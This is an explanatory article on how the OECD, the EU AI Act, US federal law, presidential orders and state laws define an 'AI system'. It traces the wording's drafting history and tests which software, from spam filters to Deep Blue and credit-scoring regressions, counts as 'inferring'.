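# "Machine-based system": the definition of AI in OECD, EU and US law

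## What does the definition say, and where did it come from?

Lawmakers in Europe, the United States and elsewhere commonly define artificial intelligence (AI) as a "machine-based system" that turns inputs into outputs such as predictions or decisions. The phrase comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that sets common standards for public policy. The OECD adopted its first definition of an "AI system" in May 2019 (the 2019 text) and revised it in November 2023 (the 2023 text). The European Union used the revised wording in its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, while US federal law still has a definition based on the 2019 text. The OECD says the Council of Europe and the United Nations also use its definition.

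A definition of this kind determines whom a law covers. Apart from its separate rules for general-purpose models, the AI Act applies only to systems that meet its definition, according to the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). Even for systems that meet the definition, the Act's duties depend on particular risks and uses, and the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

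In the United States, the exact wording of a statute has recently come to matter more. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for people who draft laws, points to the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to federal agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Congress can no longer count on an agency to fix a loose definition later. The handbook's editors also found that drafters copy definitions from one law into another, often in full, with little awareness of their original purpose.

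The OECD chose to define "AI system" rather than "AI". Its explainer on the definition, *What is AI?*, says that a system is a more tangible thing to make policy about. A regulator can inspect a hiring tool, for example, but not a research field. "AI" can mean the field, a family of techniques, or a quality that people see in a machine, and people change their minds about which machines have that quality. Optical character recognition, the software that turns scanned pages into text, once counted as AI. Most of the public no longer thinks of it that way, although it uses textbook AI methods. Even for systems, *What is AI?* acknowledges a continuum of features with no clear line between AI and other software.

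### The expert group and the 2019 text

In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital policy agreed to form an expert group. The group had more than 50 members from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities, and it met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, according to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD's list of participants includes people from DeepMind, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, the French research institute INRIA and the union federation UNI Global Union.

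In the group's description, which the OECD's *How artificial intelligence works* summarises, an AI system has three parts. Sensors collect raw data from the environment. "Operational logic" interprets the data in light of a set of objectives and produces an output. Actuators then change the environment based on that output. For instance, a credit-scoring system takes in data about borrowers and rules that people have written, and recommends a score that serves the objective of approving or denying a loan.

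This picture came from a textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that most of the definitions trace back to the OECD and, through it, to the textbook. Russell and Norvig describe an "agent" that perceives its environment and acts on it. Their "agent function" maps everything the agent has perceived so far to an action, and the OECD's "operational logic" is nearly the same idea.

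Russell and Norvig distinguish the agent function, which is mathematical, from the agent program, which is concrete software running on a physical device. The expert group's account does not keep this distinction. Sun and colleagues point out that, on this account, a self-driving car would consist of its radar, its engine and an abstract "logical mapping" between them, with no mention of the computer that does the mapping.

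The OECD published the group's deliberations as *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*. Its definition was longer than the one that became official. The first half described a machine-based system that influences its environment by making recommendations, predictions or decisions. The second half described the steps by which the system perceives environments, abstracts its perceptions into models and uses the models to formulate options. When the OECD Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019, it kept the substance of the first half, left out the steps and added a sentence on autonomy. US federal law includes the omitted steps, slightly reworded. The Recommendation is not binding, but by December 2023 the OECD's 38 members and eight other countries had signed up to it (OECD, 2024).

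### The 2023 revision

The Council had asked for a report on the Recommendation within five years. The OECD explained shortly after the change that member countries had considered a new definition urgent and decided not to wait for the report. One reason was generative AI. The other was diplomatic, as the OECD wanted its definition to align broadly with rules being prepared elsewhere, including in the EU and Japan, and openly said this would strengthen its own position in AI governance. Sun and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the OECD revised its text with the draft AI Act in view, and EU legislators then moved their final text closer to the OECD's.

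The OECD set up a working party on AI governance in 2022. The working party and its parent committee met jointly on 16 October 2023, and the committee approved a draft of the new definition. The Council adopted the definition on 8 November. The committee approved an explanatory memorandum in December, and the OECD (2024) released it on 5 March 2024.

Split into their parts, the two texts compare as follows.

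| Part | 2019 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "a machine-based system" | "a machine-based system" |
| Goals | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Operation | "can … make" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate" |
| Products | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
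| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "that can influence physical or virtual environments" |
| Variation | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

The OECD added "content" to make clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or video. The OECD says the word adds nothing technically, since content is already a subset of predictions, recommendations and decisions. A language model, for example, writes an essay by predicting one word-fragment after another. The addition of "such as" may matter more, because it turned the closed list of three outputs in the 2019 text into an open list of examples in 2023. The OECD does not discuss this change in its explanation.

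The OECD replaced "real" with "physical" because contrasting "real" with "virtual" implied that virtual environments are not real. It argued that they are real in the sense that they accept real actions from a system and send real signals back to it. "Physical" also matched the language of other international texts.

The OECD changed the last sentence for two reasons. It added "adaptiveness" to acknowledge systems that keep changing after release. It also worried that readers would take "varying levels of autonomy" to mean that a single system's autonomy rises and falls over time, when the OECD meant that some systems have more autonomy than others.

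In the remaining two edits, which are the contentious ones, the OECD removed "human-defined" because a system's objectives can be implicit or learned, and added "infers" to stress the role of input.

### How much "machine-based" excludes

Only the opening noun phrase, "machine-based system", is the same in every version. The European Commission reads "machine-based" to mean that people use machines to develop and run AI systems. "Machine" covers hardware, such as processors, memory and network equipment, and software, from operating systems to applications. The Commission also includes quantum computers, and even biological or organic systems, as long as they provide computing capacity.

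That is close to a definition of computing, since spreadsheets, lift controllers and web browsers are all machine-based. The phrase does exclude a committee that follows a rule book, and a doctor who adds up a patient's risk score on a paper form, although the same form on a hospital website would pass this part of the test. But it excludes almost nothing that a software company might sell. The Commission says that all AI systems are machine-based and gives no example of software that is not.

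Christine Custis, who wrote the entry on the 2019 text in the handbook by Adams and colleagues, makes the opposite objection, that the phrase is too limiting. Many AI systems need a person to complete them by checking an output or acting on it. Custis adds that the definition also leaves out people earlier in the supply chain, such as the workers who label training data and those who mine minerals for the hardware.

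The drafting history gives this objection some support. The expert group's description allowed people to be part of the system, since sensors and actuators "can be either machines or people". Sun and colleagues show why this was necessary with the example of a credit-scoring program. The program has no mechanical actuator to grant a loan, so it lacks one of the three parts that the group required unless the bank employee who approves the loan counts as the actuator. The adopted text leaves out sensors and actuators, and with them the provision for people such as the bank employee.

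"Machine-based" need not mean "made only of machines", so a regulator could still consider the employee's role, though nothing in the wording prompts it to. The case for counting people who label data or mine minerals as part of the system is weaker, at least if the definition is meant to establish which products a law covers. Their work matters to labour and supply-chain policy, but including them would make it harder to say where one system ends.

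Custis suggests that "engineered system", the term used in ISO/IEC 22989, might cover both people and machines. ISO/IEC 22989 is a 2022 vocabulary standard from two international standards bodies. Its definition describes an engineered system that generates "content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for human-defined objectives, so it included "content" a year before the OECD's did. FAME's *Artificial intelligence system* (2025) reproduces the definition for specialists in automated driving. As a replacement for "machine-based", which is already very broad, "engineered" would be broader still, because engineers also design bridges and assembly lines.

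### Outputs, environments, autonomy and adaptiveness

The outputs in the definition differ in how much they leave for a person to decide. In an OECD example, a self-driving car predicts whether an object is an obstacle and decides whether to brake. A driver-assistance system that flashed a warning and left the braking to the driver would be making a recommendation. The European Commission gives a similar example from recruitment, in which a suggestion to hire a candidate becomes a decision once software applies it automatically.

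However, the Commission's ranking of these outputs is muddled. It says predictions need the least human involvement, but a few paragraphs later it says decisions come from a fully automated process with no human intervention. Perhaps it meant producing an output in one passage and acting on it in the other. It also notes that software has generated predictions for decades, so the type of output alone cannot distinguish AI from older programs.

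The requirement that outputs can influence physical or virtual environments does not distinguish AI from ordinary software. A robot arm can move physical objects, and the European Commission counts digital spaces, data flows and "software ecosystems" as virtual environments. The Commission takes this part of the definition to mean that AI systems are not passive. But the definition requires only that an output *can* have an influence, and even a program that writes one line to a database alters a data flow.

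The OECD explains autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement after people have delegated a task to it. The 2023 text sets no minimum and says only that systems vary. The EU's legislators put autonomy in the definition itself, so the European Commission treats some independence from people as a necessary condition. Even a system that needs a person to type in every input meets this condition, provided that nobody controls the output by hand or specifies it exactly in advance. Most software that calculates anything would seem to qualify, but a remote-controlled crane that moves only as its operator moves the lever would not.

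Adaptiveness is the capacity to change behaviour by learning after deployment, as when a speech recogniser adjusts to its owner's voice or a music service to a listener's taste. It is optional under the AI Act, which says that a system "may" exhibit it, and the European Commission concludes that a system that never learns after its release can still be an AI system. Otherwise the law would not cover most language models, whose parameters usually stay fixed once they are in use.

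The definition mentions adaptiveness because it affects safety testing. A regulator that approves a fixed system knows what it has approved. But if the system keeps learning, the OECD explains, later changes may invalidate what its developer demonstrated at release, and an equivalent assurance would have to cover every future version under every possible stream of data. Automated tests at each update can help, for example by checking that a system certified as fair has not since become biased. Adaptiveness therefore helps a regulator decide how to supervise an AI system, but not whether something is one. The definition distinguishes AI from other software almost entirely by the word "infers" and, to a lesser degree, "objectives".

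### Systems and models

An AI system is a whole working product. An AI model is the component inside it that maps inputs to outputs, such as a trained neural network. For example, ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-3.5 is a model that powered it in early 2023. The OECD's memorandum describes a model as a core component of a system.

The OECD has not always used "model" that way. In 2019, its expert group used the word for a representation of the world around the system, which the system consults before it acts. By 2024 the OECD was also using it for any function from inputs to outputs, including one that picks actions without representing the world at all. Sun and colleagues blame this drift for much of the present confusion, and they note that a large language model fine-tuned into an assistant is not obviously a model *of* anything. Their review also found fewer instances of definitions for AI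 models (43) than for AI systems and related terms (83).

This is a practical problem for the AI Act, which gives different duties to the makers of models and the makers of systems. The Act has a separate chapter on "general-purpose AI models", roughly those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it never defines "AI model". The European Commission declared the difference between systems and general-purpose models to be outside the scope of its Guidelines. Standards bodies have not resolved the problem either. A draft amendment to the vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), would define an AI model as a "model used in an AI system", which depends on the definition of a system.

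Two disputes that Sun and colleagues discuss show why the boundary between a model and a system can matter. In China, a court convicted the developers of the chatbot app AlienChat of producing obscene material. It held them at fault, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because the app's own components had led the model to produce the material. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, then let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. Those remedies applied to the system, but the data may have remained embedded in the model.

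They propose defining the model as the trained parameters and the architecture, and the system as the model plus everything else, including the interface that handles inputs and outputs. Under this proposal, a company that retrains the parameters changes the model, while one that adds a separate content filter changes only the system. The proposal covers neural networks, but an expert system built from hand-written rules, which the OECD's definition also includes, has no trained parameters and would need a different way to separate the model from the system.

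## How did EU and US law adopt the wording, and what did they change?

Congress copied the OECD's wording in 2020, for a law about research programmes, and has not changed it since. The EU's first draft, in 2021, combined the OECD's wording with a list of techniques, and almost three years of negotiation moved it closer to the OECD's definition. As a result, the US and EU definitions begin alike but differ in most of what follows.

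### The AI Act's route to "infers"

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined an AI system as software that can produce content, predictions, recommendations, decisions or similar outputs to serve "human-defined objectives". Most of this wording came from the 2019 text. The Commission added the condition that developers had used at least one of the techniques listed in an annex.

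The annex listed three groups: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (a way of updating probabilities as evidence arrives), and search and optimisation methods. The Commission would have been able to update the list without a new law.

A list lets a company look up its own method, but the last group was very wide. A spreadsheet that forecasts sales by drawing a trend line uses a statistical approach, and a delivery planner that looks for the shortest route uses a search method. Both produce predictions or recommendations for an objective somebody chose, so both would have counted as AI systems.

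The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, agreed its position in December 2022. It removed the annex and the statistical group, saying it wanted to separate AI from simpler software. In the Council's version, an AI system has "elements of autonomy" and "infers how to achieve a given set of objectives" using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches.

The European Parliament's version of June 2023 included "machine-based system" and "explicit or implicit objectives", but it did not include "infers" or list any techniques. Negotiators for the three institutions reached a deal in December 2023, a month after the OECD adopted its revision, and the final Article 3(1) is close to the OECD's new text. Only Recital 12, a passage of the preamble that explains the definition, still mentions the techniques.

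These dates fit the feedback loop that Sun and colleagues describe. The Commission's proposal included "content" more than two years before the OECD added it, and the Council's version included "infers" eleven months before the OECD did. The dates also explain an error in the handbook by Adams and colleagues, which lists the AI Act among the laws that use the 2019 text. The proposal largely used that text, but the Act follows the 2023 text.

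Under the 2021 proposal, a company would have checked its developers' method against a list. The Act dropped the list, so the company now has to decide whether its software "infers", which is harder to establish.

The AI Act's main change to the OECD wording is to move autonomy and adaptiveness from a separate sentence into the definition itself. The definition covers a system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" applies only to adaptiveness, so the definition requires autonomy but not adaptiveness.

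The AI Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" is an odd choice, because it comes from the OECD's 2019 text and the OECD had just dropped it for fear that readers would think a single system's autonomy rises and falls. The Act applies the phrase to "a machine-based system", in the singular, which makes that misreading the more natural one grammatically. Under that reading, a spam filter that always works with the same independence would fall outside the Act. The Commission does not interpret the phrase this way, and a court is very unlikely to, but the OECD's newer wording would have avoided the question.

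The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus, a later package of amendments to the Act, added definitions of smaller companies to Article 3 but did not change the definition of an AI system.

### What Congress added

In February 2019 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a national AI strategy but gave no substantive definition of AI. Congress responded with the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The bill, introduced in March 2020, became law on 1 January 2021 as part of that year's defence act. Nathan Walker explains in the handbook by Adams and colleagues that the Act was meant to give defence and civilian agencies a shared definition.

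The definition is in the U.S. Code's chapter *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). Its first sentence is almost identical to the 2019 text. AI means a "machine-based system" that can serve "a given set of human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence "real or virtual environments". Congress left out the OECD's sentence on autonomy and put in a sentence with three steps. AI systems use machine and human-based inputs to:

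- "perceive" their surroundings, whether real or virtual;
- abstract what they perceive into models "in an automated manner"; and
- apply those models, which the statute calls "model inference", to produce "options for information or action".

A bank's fraud detector illustrates the steps. In the perceiving step, the system takes in records of card payments. In the abstracting step, a learning algorithm finds patterns that separate past frauds from honest purchases and stores them as numbers in a model. When a new payment arrives, the system runs it through the model and suggests blocking it, approving it or calling the customer.

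The steps come from the OECD's expert group, whose longer definition the OECD Council had shortened in 2019. Congress made small edits to them, one of which could matter a great deal. The expert group said that a system's models could be built manually or automatically (for example, by machine learning), but the US text keeps only "in an automated manner". This makes it hard to fit expert systems, whose rules specialists write by hand, into the US definition, though they fit easily into the group's.

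Congress also changed the group's "machine and/or human-based inputs" to "machine and human-based inputs". Taken literally, this would exclude a system that runs only on sensor readings, which Congress is unlikely to have intended.

How much these edits matter depends on whether the three steps are requirements. The first sentence uses the word "means" to define AI, while the second describes what AI systems do. An ordinary thermostat meets the first sentence's definition because it has a human-defined objective, the temperature on the dial, and makes decisions that influence a real environment. But it never abstracts anything into a model, so it counts as AI only if the steps are a description rather than requirements.

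The same chapter contains some evidence for the looser reading. The U.S. Code defines machine learning separately, as "an application of artificial intelligence" in which systems improve from data "without being explicitly programmed". This suggests that Congress thought some AI was not machine learning, and hand-written expert systems are the obvious candidate. Many readers skip the second sentence of the statutory definition. For instance, the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) gives clients the definition without the three steps.

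The US definition opens with the words "In this chapter", which limit it to a chapter that sets up a coordination office, an advisory committee and research institutes. Meeting the definition does not make a product illegal. The definition has wider influence through other laws and orders that refer to it. Congress has not revised it, and the U.S. Code credits the section only to the original Act.

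### The older definition in section 238(g)

Congress already had a definition of AI when it passed the 2020 Act. Section 238(g) of the McCain National Defense Authorization Act, which became law in August 2018 and covered the 2019 fiscal year, served the Department of Defense. It has five parts:

1. systems that perform tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", or that get better at a task by learning from data;
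2. systems that handle tasks calling for human-like abilities, such as perception, planning, communication or physical action;
3. systems "designed to think or act like a human", including neural networks;
4. sets of techniques, including machine learning, that approximate a cognitive task; and
5. systems designed to act rationally, such as software agents and robots that pursue goals.

A system needs to fit only one of these parts, and it may not need to fit any, because the section uses the word "includes" where the 2020 definition uses "means". The thermostat plausibly fits the first part, since the weather is unpredictable and nobody supervises the boiler. The expert system plausibly fits the second.

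Mark Dalton, who wrote about section 238(g) for Adams and colleagues, thinks the definition's breadth suits its original purpose. The department wanted a common vocabulary, a senior official to oversee AI and a justification for spending on it. A wide definition helps with all three and will cover techniques nobody has invented yet. But he also warns of "AI washing", in which a programme office relabels conventional software as AI to win funding. The section sets no threshold for "significant" oversight, and courts have barely interpreted it.

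Walker prefers the 2020 definition because it describes processes and does not compare machines with people. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 still refers to the older definition, as does memorandum M-25-21, in which the White House budget office told agencies in April 2025 how to use AI. Walker calls both references incorrect. For the 2022 Act this seems too strong, since Congress may use whichever definition it likes. Because both definitions remain in use, a federal agency can have one for its research programmes and another for the software it buys.

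### Three presidential orders, one definition

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 repeated the 2020 definition, including the three steps, and based several other definitions on it. As reprinted in the U.S. Code, the order defined an "AI model" as a component that uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to produce outputs from inputs. The EU's AI Act does not define that term.

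The order defined an "AI system" as any software, hardware or tool that operates "in whole or in part using AI". Because the statute had already defined AI as a kind of system, an AI system became a system that uses a system. The words "in part" also brought in products that make little use of AI. A payroll package with a small chatbot in its help menu would count as an AI system in its entirety.

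After returning to office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order and soon signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The two orders had very different aims, but the new one used the same statutory definition. Walker counts six executive orders by the two presidents between 2023 and 2025 that use it.

The most recent US order changes the name but keeps the definition. Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September as Executive Order 14434. It directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in websites, letters, reports and other non-statutory documents. According to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a page that tracks the change, agencies also may "not acknowledge" the old terms where the order applies.

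The order defines Super Intelligence as the technologies that 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) already covers, so it includes the bank's fraud detector. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

For now this is a matter of vocabulary. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that statutes, contracts and state laws will keep using "AI", so organisations will have to manage two terms that may not always refer to the same systems. Federal agencies have the same difficulty. Giella found a State Department page where an initiative was described as the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", but "AI" appeared four times further down.

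The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose legislation defining Super Intelligence. The proposal was also to address whether the new definition should replace the existing one, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Inside the Suits gave the deadline as 28 November 2026 and listed the proposal as pending on 8 November. The order requires Kratsios to send the proposal to the president, so the deadline could pass without the public seeing a draft. Just over a week after the deadline, Giella still gave the 2020 wording as the legal meaning of the new term.

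If the drafters of a new definition keep the present scope, Congress would only be changing a label, but if they use "super intelligence" in the industry's sense, most of what federal law now calls AI would fall outside the definition. Representative Ted Lieu of California has said that Congress will not use "SI" except for a frontier language model that has reached or is close to superintelligence. Giella also reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it.

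### State laws and the Council of Europe

State laws mostly came later than Congress's, and several use the newer OECD wording. Colorado's 2024 act on AI and consumer protection, for example, defines an AI system as any machine-based system that, "for any explicit or implicit objective", infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. The legislature kept the OECD's "infers" and "content" but left out autonomy and adaptiveness, so it did not have to decide whether either was optional. Colorado had postponed the act's implementation by March 2026, when Adams and colleagues published their handbook.

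| Part | AI Act, Article 3(1) | US statutory definition | Colorado's 2024 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "a machine-based system" | "a machine-based system" | "any machine-based system" |
| Goals | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for any explicit or implicit objective" |
| Operation | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate" | "can … make", followed by the three steps | "infers from the inputs the system receives how to generate" |
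| Products | "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, recommendations or decisions" | "outputs, including content, decisions, predictions, or recommendations" |
| Effect | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | not mentioned | not mentioned |
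| Adaptiveness | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | not mentioned | not mentioned |

Colorado's definition is broad, and the legislature relied on other parts of the act to narrow it. Rumman Chowdhury, who wrote about the act for Adams and colleagues, explains that its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, those used for consequential decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, credit and healthcare. The act also exempts calculators, spell-checkers, antivirus software and video games, among others, unless they make such decisions. Legislators probably exempted calculators because they were not confident that their definition of AI excluded them.

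Texas used Colorado's sentence in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025. California instead defines AI as "an engineered or machine-based system" that varies in its level of autonomy and can infer how to generate outputs, in a 2024 law that standardised the term across its statutes. Custis suggested "engineered" as a replacement for "machine-based", but California uses both. Its definition gives no examples of outputs. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, defines an AI *model* in nearly the same words, so reading the two laws together wouldn't help a company tell a model from a system.

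The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, stayed closest to the OECD's wording. Its 2024 convention on AI and human rights repeats the 2023 definition almost word for word, including the separate sentence on autonomy and adaptiveness.

### Does the US wording cover a text generator?

The statutory definition, which Congress wrote almost two years before the release of ChatGPT, limits AI's outputs to "predictions, recommendations or decisions". It does not include "content", and it does not use "such as" to mark the list as examples. A chatbot's poem about the sea, for instance, is not a recommendation or a decision, and it is not obviously a prediction.

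Walker argues that the definition covers the chatbot anyway. The chatbot generates text by predicting one word fragment at a time. People supply its inputs, both as users and through the data developers train the model on. The three steps also describe how the model learns and is then used.

The first of these arguments is technically right, but a determined lawyer could contest it. The statute requires predictions "influencing real or virtual environments". The model's predictions are internal steps, thousands of them for a long answer, and only the finished poem influences the reader. The OECD's view that content is already a subset of the three listed products supports Walker. However, the OECD published that explanation years after Congress had copied the text, so it is weak evidence of what Congress meant.

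The argument from the three steps seems stronger. The last step refers to "options for information or action", and a chatbot's answer is information in the ordinary sense. Training fits the middle step well, since software automatically abstracts a large amount of text into a model. The first step fits less well, because "perceive" has to include reading a prompt.

Presidents have also assumed that the definition covers generative AI. Biden's order, as reprinted in the U.S. Code, adopted the statutory definition and described generative AI as a "class of AI models" that produce synthetic content such as text and images. Trump's 2026 order justifies the new name by citing the capabilities of "today's frontier systems", many of which generate text. Renaming the technologies in 9401(3) because of those systems would make little sense if 9401(3) did not include them. But since *Loper Bright*,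 a court need not defer to the executive branch's reading of an unclear statute.

Walker writes that without the word "generate", readers could wrongly conclude that creative or random outputs fall outside the definition. A chatbot can give a different poem each time and invent facts that nobody asked for, which is hard to describe as making predictions for a set of "human-defined objectives". Most courts would probably agree with Walker that this is a misreading. A company could still use it to argue that a law based on the 2020 definition doesn't apply, but not under the AI Act or Colorado's act, which both name "content".

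The older definition in section 238(g), from 2018, avoids the problem. It covers tasks that require human-like communication, such as writing a poem on request, and it mentions neural networks by name. Walker considers this definition outdated, but on this point it covers modern chatbots more clearly than the one that was meant to improve on it.

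## Which systems count as "inferring"?

Under the AI Act, a program must infer how to generate its outputs to count as an AI system rather than ordinary software. The European Commission calls the capability to infer a "key, indispensable condition". The rest of the definition excludes little. Villalobos-Quesada, in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, points out that rule-based spell-checkers, tax calculators and appointment schedulers all run on machines, have objectives and produce outputs that can influence their surroundings. The autonomy requirement could exclude more, but neither the Act nor the Commission specifies how much autonomy a system needs.

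### Running a model or building one

In machine learning, "inference" usually means running a finished model on a new input, as a spam filter does each time it checks an email. Statisticians use the word for drawing general conclusions from a sample of data. That is closer to building the filter, when developers run a learning algorithm on thousands of emails that people have labelled to find the patterns that indicate spam.

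The choice of meaning determines whether ordinary software, such as a tax calculator, counts as inferring. The calculator infers if running a program on an input is enough, because it gets the amount owed from the figures that someone typed in. It does not infer if the system must have derived something from data, because people wrote all its rules.

The OECD tried to cover both meanings. Its memorandum says that inference generally refers to generating an output from an input, typically after deployment, but that the wording of the definition also covers the "build phase", when developers derive a model from data.

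EU legislators combined the meanings too. Recital 12 describes the capability to infer as both "the process of obtaining the outputs" and a capability "to derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". The European Commission assigns obtaining outputs mainly to the use phase and deriving models mainly to the build phase. It emphasises the build phase more than the OECD does, reading the words "infers, how to generate outputs" as referring to that phase. A spam filter that stopped learning before its release is therefore still an AI system because of how its developers built it.

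Recital 12 names two groups of techniques that enable inference while a system is being built, machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", the second of which infer from "encoded knowledge or symbolic representation of the task". It also excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons". An expert system for medical diagnosis seems to fit both the second group and the exclusion, since it reasons from encoded knowledge and doctors supplied all of its rules.

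Before the Commission published its Guidelines, *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) proposed deciding which systems infer by emphasising the word "how" in the Act's definition. On this reading, a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, is not AI, however complex it is, because people specified how it works. A system that decides asylum claims by a method it learned from data is AI. If the asylum system instead applies logical rules that people wrote, it counts as AI only if it first works out a method for deciding the case and then uses that method.

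Hermanns and colleagues doubt that any purely logic-based system does this, and the logicians they informally asked did not think so either. Their reading fits the wording of Article 3(1) well, but under it the recital's "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" would cover almost no systems. They allow that expert systems with extensive knowledge bases might be an exception. The Commission later included expert systems without this hesitation.

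### What the Commission includes and excludes

The European Commission's examples of machine learning include spam filters trained on labelled emails, drug-discovery software that groups chemical compounds without labels, language models that learn to predict the next word fragment, and robot arms that learn to grasp objects by trial and error. Its examples of logic- and knowledge-based systems include early medical expert systems, language software built on grammatical rules, and "search and optimisation methods".

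It then excludes four types of system, some of which it says can infer, but only "in a narrow manner":

- Aids to mathematical optimisation, such as machine learning that approximates the physics of clouds so that a conventional weather forecast runs faster.
- Basic data processing, such as a database query that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month.
- Classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding a good enough solution, as in a traditional chess program.
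- Simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature as the forecast for tomorrow.

The exclusion of basic data processing follows directly from Recital 12, since people have specified every step of the query. The reasons for excluding optimisation aids and simple prediction are harder to find in the Act. The cloud component learns from data just as a spam filter does. The Commission excludes it because the learning only speeds up an established calculation, but the definition in Article 3(1) does not depend on the purpose of the learning. The Commission concedes that a simple prediction system may technically use machine learning, but excludes it "due to its performance" without saying what level of performance would bring a system within the definition.

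The Commission also suggests that long-established use can indicate that a system does only basic data processing. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), a statement from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, calls this reasoning "bizarre" and argues that a system's age should be irrelevant. The Commission's first example of machine learning is a spam filter that learns from labelled emails, and such filters have been common since the early 2000s.

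### Deep Blue

Chess is a good test of these categories, because the OECD and the Commission have both discussed it. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used a version of minimax. A minimax program looks several moves ahead and uses a formula, such as one that counts the pieces, to score the positions it could reach. It assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose one move leads to a score of +5 or −3, depending on the reply, and another leads to +1 or 0. The program picks the second move, because its worst outcome is 0 rather than −3.

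The OECD uses Deep Blue as an example of how a hand-built system can contribute to its own intelligence. Engineers gave it the rules of chess, which are enough to play legal moves but not good ones. The good moves came largely from "its prodigious ability to reason about future trajectories in the game", so on this account the important inference happens during use.

Of the European Commission's exclusions, the chess program that uses minimax is the hardest to reconcile with the rest of the Commission's text. The Commission excludes it because it can assess positions "without requiring prior learning from data", but includes expert systems, which do not learn from data either. The Commission also counts searching among the operations by which logic-based systems reason, and minimax is a search method. A chess program works on a symbolic representation of its task, which is almost exactly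 how Recital 12 describes the techniques that enable inference.

The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell, writing about the 2023 text in the handbook by Adams and colleagues, agrees that Deep Blue does not infer, in either the colloquial or the technical sense. But she regards Deep Blue as AI, so she concludes that "infers" is the wrong word for a definition of AI. Deep Blue does not infer in the machine-learning sense, but the Commission also cites the ISO/IEC vocabulary standard, which defines inference as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises". A program that works out that a move will lose its queen arguably does this.

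AlphaZero, a later program from DeepMind, started with only the rules of chess and learned to judge positions by playing against itself. Under the Guidelines, it would be an AI system, while Deep Blue would not. Neither program needs regulating under the AI Act, but businesses use similar search methods to assign staff to shifts, and the Act lists some systems that allocate tasks to workers as high-risk.

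### Logistic regression and credit scoring

Logistic regression is a more pressing case. It estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact about the borrower, such as income or the number of late payments, and each w is the weight given to that fact. If z is 0, the estimated probability of default is 50%, and if z is −2, it is about 12%. People choose the form of the equation. An algorithm then finds the values of b and the weights that best fit the records of past borrowers. Anyone could then work out a new applicant's score by hand.

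Whether linear and logistic regression count as AI matters to banks and insurers. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) explains that lenders commonly use these methods for credit scoring, and insurers use them for life and health underwriting. *When is Artificial Intelligence High Risk?* (2025), from Leaseurope, the trade body for European leasing companies, says that the Act treats systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit scores as high-risk unless an exemption applies, but that this entry does not cover systems for detecting financial fraud. If these methods are not AI, many systems that would have been high-risk fall outside the Act.

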